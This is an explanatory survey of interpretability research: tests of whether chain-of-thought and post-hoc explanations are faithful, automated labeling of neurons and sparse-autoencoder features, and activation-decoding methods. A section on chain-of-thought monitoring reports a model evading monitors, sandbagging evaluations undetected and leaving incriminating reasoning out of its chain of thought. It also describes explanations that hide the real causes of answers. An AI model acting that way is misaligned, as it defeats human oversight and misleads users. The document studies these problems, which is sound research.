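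On the algebra problems, the full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On the school science questions it almost never did, and the model could answer nearly all of those without reasoning. But a model can rely on its reasoning without becoming more accurate. Reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA and lowered it on HellaSwag, though the model relied on it more on both tasks than on the school science questions.

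The dots did not improve accuracy, and the paraphrases worked about as well as the originals. In this model, at least, the benefit seems to have come from the meaning of the text.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and as the problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model stops depending on its reasoning once it can confidently answer without it, and that a less capable model may be the better choice where faithful reasoning matters.

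If the answer changes, the model did not ignore the text, but it may not have used the text in the way the sentences describe. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Even if the model settled on its answer beforehand, it could still have described its reasons accurately. It might also have noticed the planted mistake and worked around it without comment. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and they acknowledge that they have no independent way to see the model's real reasoning and check their results against it.

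The same tests can compare ways of prompting. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes methods in which the model breaks a question into smaller ones and answers those. Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did.

### Editing the question

Reasons given after the answer need a different test. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a few words into the input and, if the prediction changes, check whether the new explanation mentions any of those words.

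In one item, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, and explained that not all men are tall. With "blue" inserted before "suit", it switched to contradiction and explained that a man is not a tall person. The explanation didn't mention the color, even though adding it had changed the prediction.

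Atanasova and colleagues tested T5 models trained on human explanations. They inserted words into each input, some random and some proposed by a trained editor model, and looked for insertions that changed the model's prediction but were missing from its explanation. They found at least one for 31 to 59 percent of test items, depending on the model and dataset. They warn against treating these numbers as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the search targets failures and tries only a limited number of candidates. An insertion may also have changed the prediction by shifting the model's attention to other words, so an explanation that omits the inserted word could still be faithful.

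They also built a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. On ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense, the prediction changed for 23 to 40 percent of items.

Siegel and colleagues noticed that a model could get a perfect score on the insertion test by repeating its whole input as the explanation. They also objected to counting only changes in the top answer. An insertion that moves a probability from 49 to 51 percent counts as important, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 percent doesn't. Their correlational counterfactual test measures how far the whole distribution shifts, from $P$ before the insertion to $Q$ after it:

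$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

If the probabilities of three labels go from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the shift is 0.7. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Copying the input no longer helps, because a model scores well only if it mentions influential words more often than unimportant ones.

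The two tests can rank the same model's explanations in opposite orders. When the largest Llama 2 model explained its answers afterwards, its explanations failed to mention influential insertions 24.1 percent of the time on ECQA and 29.3 percent on e-SNLI, so the ECQA explanations looked slightly better. But the correlation between how much an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it was 0.083 on ECQA and 0.411 on e-SNLI. Explanations on ECQA were long and tended to repeat the question, so they mentioned most insertions whether or not they mattered. Even 0.411 is a modest correlation, and the correlation test inserts only single adjectives and adverbs. An illogical explanation can also score well on it if it contains the right words.

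Later versions simplify the test or adapt it to other models. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) goes back to checking whether the top answer changes but keeps the correlation, and the resulting score predicts most of the variation in the original score. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows that without the correlation, a model with stable answers can score high even if it never mentions an edit. Only a changed answer can count as a failure, so if 5 percent of edits change the answer, the model scores at least 0.95.

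Single words are also a crude way to alter a question. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead changes whole concepts, such as a person's gender. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and preferred the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the genders were swapped and nothing else changed, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

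To measure this systematically, a second model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one of them is changed or removed. The effect of a concept $C$ is the average difference between the model's answers to the altered questions and its answers to the original:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb{C}'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\big\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

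Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Matton and colleagues also record how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across the concepts in a question.

On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. Each result comes from only 30 questions and the intervals are wide, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose and said that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed any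 mention of the men's wealth, it often picked the one who had asked for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth had apparently triggered the refusals. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned wealth. Matton and colleagues interpret this as an effect of safety training that the explanations hide.

This kind of omission was more common in GPT-4o's explanations, while GPT-3.5's more often obscured an actual social bias. A user might reasonably prefer GPT-4o's explanations despite their lower score.

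### Predicting new answers from an explanation

All of these tests look for causes that an explanation leaves out. One can also test whether the content it does include leads to correct expectations about the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability, meaning how well an explanation of one answer lets a person infer the model's answers to related questions.

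They divide it into two measures. Let $C^*$ be the set of altered questions for which the explanation implies some answer. Precision is the share of these on which the implied answer $h(x')$ matches the model's actual answer $o_{x'}$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h(x')=o_{x'}]$$

Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C^*$, so it is high when the explanation covers a varied set.

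Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A tester writes ten altered questions. Six are about other birds, so the explanation implies a "yes" for each. The other four are about bats and insects, which the explanation doesn't cover, so they don't count. The model answers "yes" for sparrows, owls, gulls and pigeons but "no" for penguins and ostriches. A reader relying on the explanation would predict four of the six answers correctly, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The model was right about penguins, so the fault is in the explanation, which stated a rule the model doesn't follow.

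On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1 percent when it reasoned before answering and 83.9 percent when it explained afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77 percent either way. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning first to do better but found no clear difference, which matches the mixed results Siegel and colleagues got when they compared the two orders. Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (correlation about 0.01), so training on human approval would probably not improve precision.

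Precision alone doesn't show how often readers would have been right anyway. Mayne and colleagues therefore start from explanation utility, here the gain over a reader who sees only the model's original answer, and divide it by the largest possible gain:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, this normalized simulatability gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33 percent.

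They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the pairs come from real records, such as two heart patients who differ in at most two characteristics. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as readers. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 36.5 percent. In the best cases, they corrected about a third of the readers' errors.

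Some explanations made readers' predictions worse. In about 15 percent of cases for the smallest models and 6 to 9 percent for larger ones, all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. One such case is a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

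Mayne and colleagues then replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for Gemma 3. Self-explanations had a small but statistically clear advantage in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But in each family, the other model's explanation provided roughly 90 percent of the benefit or more, so most of what readers learn from a self-explanation may be what any competent model would say to defend that answer.

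Other results from 2026 are also positive. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had both people and models predict a model's answers before and after seeing its explanations, and Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as favorable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests a different kind of self-explanation, in which a model edits an input to change its own prediction. The share of edits that did change the prediction rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

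This result and the finding that larger models are less faithful can both be true, because the tests measure different things. A larger model can depend less on its written reasoning, which lowers its score when researchers cut the reasoning short, and still be better at predicting its own answers. Mayne and colleagues found a clear benefit from size only among smaller open-weight models, and no clear trend among proprietary ones.

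### Consistency and faithfulness

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that many of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model's answers could be perfectly consistent with its stated rule because it applies that rule, or because some other process happens to produce answers that fit.

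The objection is clearest for a metric in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*. The model first answers a question with its own explanation as context. It then edits the explanation to support a different answer and, in a new session, answers the question with the edited version. If the answer switches as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But the switch shows only that the model follows text in its context. It doesn't show whether the original explanation had anything to do with the original answer.

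Parcalabescu and Frank propose comparing how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. This is close to the feature importance agreement that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested earlier, and it also works from inputs and outputs.

Whether the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, so consistent behavior is most of what their definition requires. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to the model's reasoning process, which consistent behavior can't establish. Being able to predict the model may be enough for someone deciding whether to trust it on similar patients, but someone worried that it will behave differently in untested circumstances needs more. Mayne and colleagues warn that their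 measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

### Monitoring a model through its reasoning

AI developers now check chains of thought for signs of misconduct, usually by having another model read them. Korbak and colleagues argued for this in a 2025 paper with several coauthors from OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's summary, *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, they consider chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor what AI agents do.

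Reasoning is useful to a monitor if it contains evidence of any misbehavior, a property researchers call monitorability. It doesn't have to be complete. A chain of thought that omits half the reasons for a decision can still reveal that a model plans to cheat on a test. The truncation results also give some reason for optimism about monitoring hard tasks, because models relied most on written reasoning on tasks they did poorly on without it. A model that needs many steps to plan a deception may have to write some of them down.

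But monitorability can fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the full documentation describes the decrease as substantial and present at most output lengths.

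*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes documentation of two conditions under which OpenAI tested Astra. In the first, the testers did not interfere with the model's signals to the monitor, and in the second, they pushed it to evade the monitor. When pushed, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks the testers had asked it to do.

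According to OpenAI, the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to, and Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference fits the older truncation results, though models will probably need less reasoning for a given task as they improve. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

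## Labels for neurons and features, written from example texts

Researchers usually have a second model, rather than the target model, write the labels for neurons and features. The second model receives only example texts and a record of how strongly the neuron or feature responded to the words in them, with no weights or activation vectors. It has to infer what the texts have in common, much as a person would.

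MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022), a forerunner of this approach in computer vision, describes a neuron from the image regions that activate it. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), MILAN looks for the description $d$ that has the highest pointwise mutual information with those regions $E$, which is $\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)$. The second term penalizes descriptions that would suit almost any image, so "a dog's ear" can score higher than "an animal".

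### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did the same for text. Their target model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. GPT-4 wrote a label for every one of them, in a procedure with three steps:

1. The researchers ran a large set of text excerpts through the target model and recorded the neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 then received the excerpts with the highest activations and wrote a short description. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, put the numbers at 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which GPT-4 saw the top five.
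2. A simulator, also GPT-4, received only the description and some other excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

Suppose the label is "baked goods" and the excerpt is "the warm bread and cake". The neuron's true activations on the five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 9, 1 and 3. The means are 2.8 and 2.6. With $a_t$ for the true values and $s_t$ for the simulated ones, the score is

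$$r=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t(s_t-\bar s)^2}}=\frac{53.6}{\sqrt{60.8\times57.2}}\approx0.91$$

The score is high even though the simulator predicted half the true value for "cake". Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling all five predictions would leave the score at 0.91.

Few real labels did this well. OpenAI's announcement, published under the same title, reports over 1,000 neurons with labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count about 1,700 neurons at that level, or 0.6 percent. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores fell in deeper layers and dropped sharply for larger target models, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to label a current model this way. GPT-4 also wrote worse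 labels than people did.

A more readable prompt improved the explanations written by GPT-3.5, but not those written by the stronger GPT-4. The original prompt listed every token next to its activation, which makes the text hard to read. Lee and colleagues instead showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but stayed at about 0.12 with GPT-4 regardless of the format.

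Bills and colleagues got much higher scores when they explained directions in activation space instead of single neurons. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated. The average score in layer 10 rose to 0.718. But this search selects directions that are easy to describe, and the model may not use them.

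### From neurons to features

Neurons are hard to label partly because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A layer has several thousand neurons, and a model probably represents many more concepts than that. It can do so by representing each concept as a direction that spans several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with chess at (1, 0), rain at (0, 1) and Latin at (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both chess and Latin, so no short label fits it. The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. A text about chess in the rain would produce (1, 1), which points in the direction for Latin.

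A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives its two steps, where $x$ is an activation, $z$ is a longer vector with one entry per feature, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is how active that feature is. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. In the classic version the penalty is the sum of their absolute values:

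$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

In the example, an autoencoder could rebuild the activation (0.7, 0.7) from chess and rain at 0.7 each, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or from Latin alone at 1, for a penalty of λ. The error is zero either way, so training favors Latin alone. But for the text about chess in the rain, Latin at about 1.4 also has a smaller penalty than chess and rain at 1 each, so the autoencoder would tend to use the Latin feature even though that concept isn't in the text.

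Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that labels for sparse autoencoder features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons. The gap remained when they counted only the most active neurons at each token. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features, so the features are not a fixed list of the model's concepts. Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation at once, so they don't need a dictionary of features.

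### Cheaper tests for millions of features

Paulo and colleagues labeled sparse autoencoders that have up to 262,000 features each, and simulating every token for that many features takes a lot of compute. A feature is also inactive on nearly all text, so predicting whether it is active matters more than how strongly. They therefore replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model reads the label and an excerpt and decides whether the excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether they are the ones on which the feature is active.

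A label can score differently on fuzzing and detection. If a feature is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, the label "the word bank" would do well on fuzzing, which only tests whether the label picks out the right token, and worse on detection.

The table shows costs with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model and how closely each score matched people's ratings of 81 labels against texts.

| Test | What the scorer decides | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
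|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the feature is at each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Whether the excerpt activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | How similar the label and the excerpt are, using a small model | About $50 | 0.32 |

The research group EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with its method would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

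The choice of example texts affects what a label covers. When Paulo and colleagues generated labels from only the most strongly activating texts, the labels were concise and specific but often missed texts that activated the feature weakly. Sampling evenly across the range of activations made some labels too broad to be informative. Their excerpts were 32 tokens long, so a feature that depends on a longer context would probably get a poor label with either method.

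Another way to save money is to train a small explainer. In a pipeline from 2024, a language model wrote candidate descriptions for each neuron, a simulator scored them on held-out text, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned from the highest-scoring descriptions. The small model described neurons better than GPT-4o-mini. Researchers have since fine-tuned models on feature labels to describe features from the vectors themselves.

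Another test uses new texts written to fit the label. In SASC, a method Atkinson and Feucht describe, a model writes these texts, and the score is how much more strongly the unit responds to them than to unrelated text. SASC recovered 88 percent of the known descriptions of a set of artificial units. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that this figure is inflated, because the example texts came from the same dataset as the descriptions.

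### High scores for inaccurate labels

Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of the best labels from Bills and colleagues, those that scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered it.

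The neurons were active on 64 percent of the text that fit their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50 percent of the text that activated the neurons (recall), for an F1 score of 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday, but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score did not mean a more accurate label.

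The original scoring missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the top five excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5 percent, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score.

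As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose drawing test cases from the meaning of the label as well as from the neuron's activations. This requires a label with a definite meaning, but more than 30 percent of the labels in the dataset contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language may be a better medium for explanations, although it would be less readable than ordinary text.

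Newer tests cover more of the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 excerpts from across the feature's activation range and 50 random ones on which it is inactive. It adds up to 50 harder negatives, on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. A label that is slightly too broad should fail on these but would rarely fail on random text.

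Human evaluations have had the same gap. *Beyond Top Activations* notes that crowdsourced raters typically see only the inputs with the highest activations. It proposes choosing the most informative inputs and combining noisy ratings statistically. Together, these methods make testing across the whole range of activations about 40 times cheaper.

### Labels for what a feature does

An accurate description of the texts that activate a neuron may not explain what the neuron does. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. The label "periods" would fit whether the neuron causes the model to capitalize the next word or counts sentences.

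Huang and colleagues tested this with an intervention. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a neuron carries the year, then replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27 percent of the labels.

Editing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as editing neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where the effect was somewhat larger. Editing neurons chosen by how well their activations tracked the concept had a much larger effect. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. This may reflect how the model stores concepts as much as the quality of the labels, because a concept spread over hundreds of neurons would survive the loss of any one of them, however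 accurate its label.

Bills and colleagues did have a causal test of their own. In ablation scoring, the researcher replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output probabilities change, compared with the change from replacing them with the neuron's average:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{change with simulated activations}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{change with the average activation}]}$$

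A score of 1 means the simulated values work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than the average. This score took a lot of compute to calculate, so the project mostly used correlation, which its researchers considered a reasonable proxy.

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argued in 2025 that labels drawn from inputs miss what a feature does to the output, and Paulo and colleagues had already found such cases. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Labeling the effect can be easier because the label only has to describe a pattern in what the model writes, rather than summarize everything the model computed before that point.

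To score an output-based label $z$, Paulo and colleagues let the target model write some text with the feature amplified, $i$, and some without, $g$. A second model then estimates how likely the label is given each text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid i)-\log p(z\mid g)\big]$$

If amplifying the feature makes the model write about fame and esteem, the label "words about reputation" becomes more likely and the score rises. Features must be compared at the same intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, so an input-based pipeline may discard some of the features with the clearest effects.

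Even a selective feature may matter little to the output. *From Correlation to Cause* trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found features that respond strongly to particular names. In prompts where two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, the model has to name the recipient. Removing one of these features weakened the model's preference for the right name, but the model was still correct on 98 percent of prompts with fifteen removed at once. More selective features tended to have less effect (correlation −0.56). The study covers one small model, one task and fifteen features, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

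### The random-network control

In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that automated labeling also gives good scores on randomly initialized networks. Such a network has random weights and has learned nothing about language, so a good score alone isn't evidence that a model has learned the concept in the label.

A simple explanation may be that even a network with random weights turns different words into different vectors, and a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that is active mainly on the word "most". The label "the word most" would be accurate and score well, but it would not show that training produced the feature.

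This suggests running the same pipeline on a copy of the model with random weights and counting only the difference in scores. If labels average 0.80 on the trained model and 0.75 on the random one, then most of the 0.80 reflects patterns in the text that any network would pass along. Paulo and colleagues applied a related control to their output-based labels, randomizing the autoencoder rather than the model. The trained autoencoder's features scored higher than the random one's, especially under stronger interventions, which is some evidence that high output-based scores are harder to get from random features.

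### How good labels are in 2026

Paulo and colleagues picked features from a single sentence without regard to score. The labels' detection scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. The label at 0.95 was for feminine pronouns and other words that indicate a woman. The one at 0.63 was for a broad category, verbs "indicating necessity, ability, preparedness, or opportunity".

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found lower mean detection scores on a small model, Pythia-160M. The means were between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the source of the text. On this scale, the score is the chance that the scoring model ranks an activating excerpt above an inactive one, so with a typical label it ranks about two pairs in three correctly.

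Their main question was whether a feature keeps its score when researchers repeat the evaluation with a different but equally reasonable setup. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table shows the results for Apertus-8B, the larger of the two models. Purity, the fourth measure, is whether the feature's highest activations occur only on the concept in its label.

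| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw of example texts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the labels | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the same label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on scores except in fuzzing, but drawing a new random set of examples changed the scores of individual features almost completely. The averages stayed fairly stable, so reporting only a mean hides this problem. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Score changes are harder to interpret when the source of the texts changes, since a feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores also shifted between two collections of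 general web text.

Fuzzing does poorly here, although it agreed best with people in the earlier comparison by Paulo and colleagues. I would put more weight on the newer result, because the earlier comparison covered only 81 labels and did not test whether the scores would repeat. If rewording a label changes its score, the score is a poor basis for choosing between labels.

Setup choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder did, on every measure and both models. Many papers compare autoencoders by these scores, often with a single draw, so some of the differences they report may be noise. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation over several draws and reporting the intraclass correlation along with the text source, the sampling method and the explainer. They tested only whether the scores are repeatable, not whether they are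 accurate.

The scoring models seem to be a smaller problem, though reliable scoring doesn't make the labels more accurate. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's judgments matched people's 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74, and that its scores correlated with GPT-5's at between 0.81 and 0.94.

Checking labels by hand is still slow. *DECODE* (2026) has experts diagnose why the interpretation of a feature failed. To build its reference set, one researcher and Claude Opus 4.8 each assessed 233 features, which took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. At that rate, an autoencoder with 131,000 features would take about 4,500 hours.

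## Decoding an activation by feeding it to a language model

To learn what a model represents at one point in a text, a researcher can give the whole activation to a language model, called a verbalizer, which writes a description or answers a question about it. This is quicker than looking up the label of every feature active there, and many of those labels would be poor. However, a verbalizer can guess. It may correctly write that the Eiffel Tower question concerns France even if it did not get this from the activation.

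### From an activation to a single token

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, is the simplest of these methods and produces no sentences. It takes $W_U$, the matrix that turns a model's final vector into token scores, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

$$p_i^{\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,h_i^{\ell})$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. For the Eiffel Tower question, the top token at the last position might be "France" halfway through the model and "euro" near the end. That would suggest the model identifies the country before the currency.

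*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the logit lens seems to work, a model may represent the same feature differently in different layers, while $W_U$ fits only the last layer. To correct for this, the tuned lens learns a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ for each layer and applies $W_U$ to $Ah+b$ instead of $h$.

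Both lenses can only rank tokens. If an activation represents that the user is a nervous beginner, no single token expresses it.

### Moving an activation into a second prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, get whole sentences by letting a model continue its computation in a new context. The target model first processes a source prompt, and the researcher saves one activation. A model then processes a second prompt, which asks for the information of interest, and the researcher overwrites one of its activations with the saved one:

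$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*}\leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The bar marks the second run, and $i^*$ and $\ell^*$ are the position and layer where we insert the vector. The function $f$ usually leaves the vector unchanged if the same model does both runs, and maps it into the second model's activation space if the models differ. From layer $\ell^*$ onward, the model computes as usual and generates a continuation.

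Suppose the saved activation comes from the word "CEO" in the source prompt. The second prompt could be "cat → cat; 12 → 12; hello → hello; ?", with the saved activation replacing the one at the question mark. The examples set up a pattern of copying, so the model should repeat whatever the last position represents. If it writes "CEO", the activation still identifies the word. Other prompts, such as "Tell me facts about X" or "The capital of X is", can elicit other information when the saved activation replaces the one at X.

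From layer 10 onward, a copying prompt predicted the model's eventual next token better than either lens did in all four models tested. The method needs no training, yet of 12 tasks that ask for an attribute of something, such as a country's capital, it clearly beat trained classifiers on six and did about as well on five. It can also show how a representation changes across layers. For the last word of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions began with Great Britain, moved to the Great Depression and ended with Alexander.

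*SelfIE* (2024) works in much the same way and has a model explain its own activations.

Neither method separates what the activation contains from what the model adds afterwards. If the activation represents France and the prompt asks for a capital, the later layers can supply "Paris" from knowledge stored in their weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later computation and that nothing else from the source prompt can influence the output.

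An activation can also carry information about text the model has yet to write. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, saved a small Llama model's activations at a paragraph break and put them into a prompt that contained nothing but a paragraph break. They then compared the model's continuation with the original next paragraph, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning:

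| What the model received | Similarity to the original paragraph |
|---|---|
| An empty prompt | 0.20 |
| The saved activations | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations were slightly less informative than five tokens of the coming paragraph. This information still isn't clearly privileged, because someone who had read the preceding text could also have guessed the topic.

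### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Ordinary training never gives a language model a middle-layer vector in place of a word, so a verbalizer without further training has not learned to process this kind of input. Barez and colleagues describe LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, as a way to fix this with fine-tuning.

Another language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with a question and its answer. The target model processes the control prompt, and the researchers record its activations $h$. The verbalizer receives these activations and the question $q$, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to produce the answer $a$ by minimizing $-\log P(a\mid q,h)$. Because the answers all come from the source text, the training data includes no independent findings about what the target was representing.

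Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to more varied tasks. They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about system prompts, taken from LatentQA.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a movie review is positive or a statement is true.
- Context prediction, in which the oracle receives the activations for 1 to 20 tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

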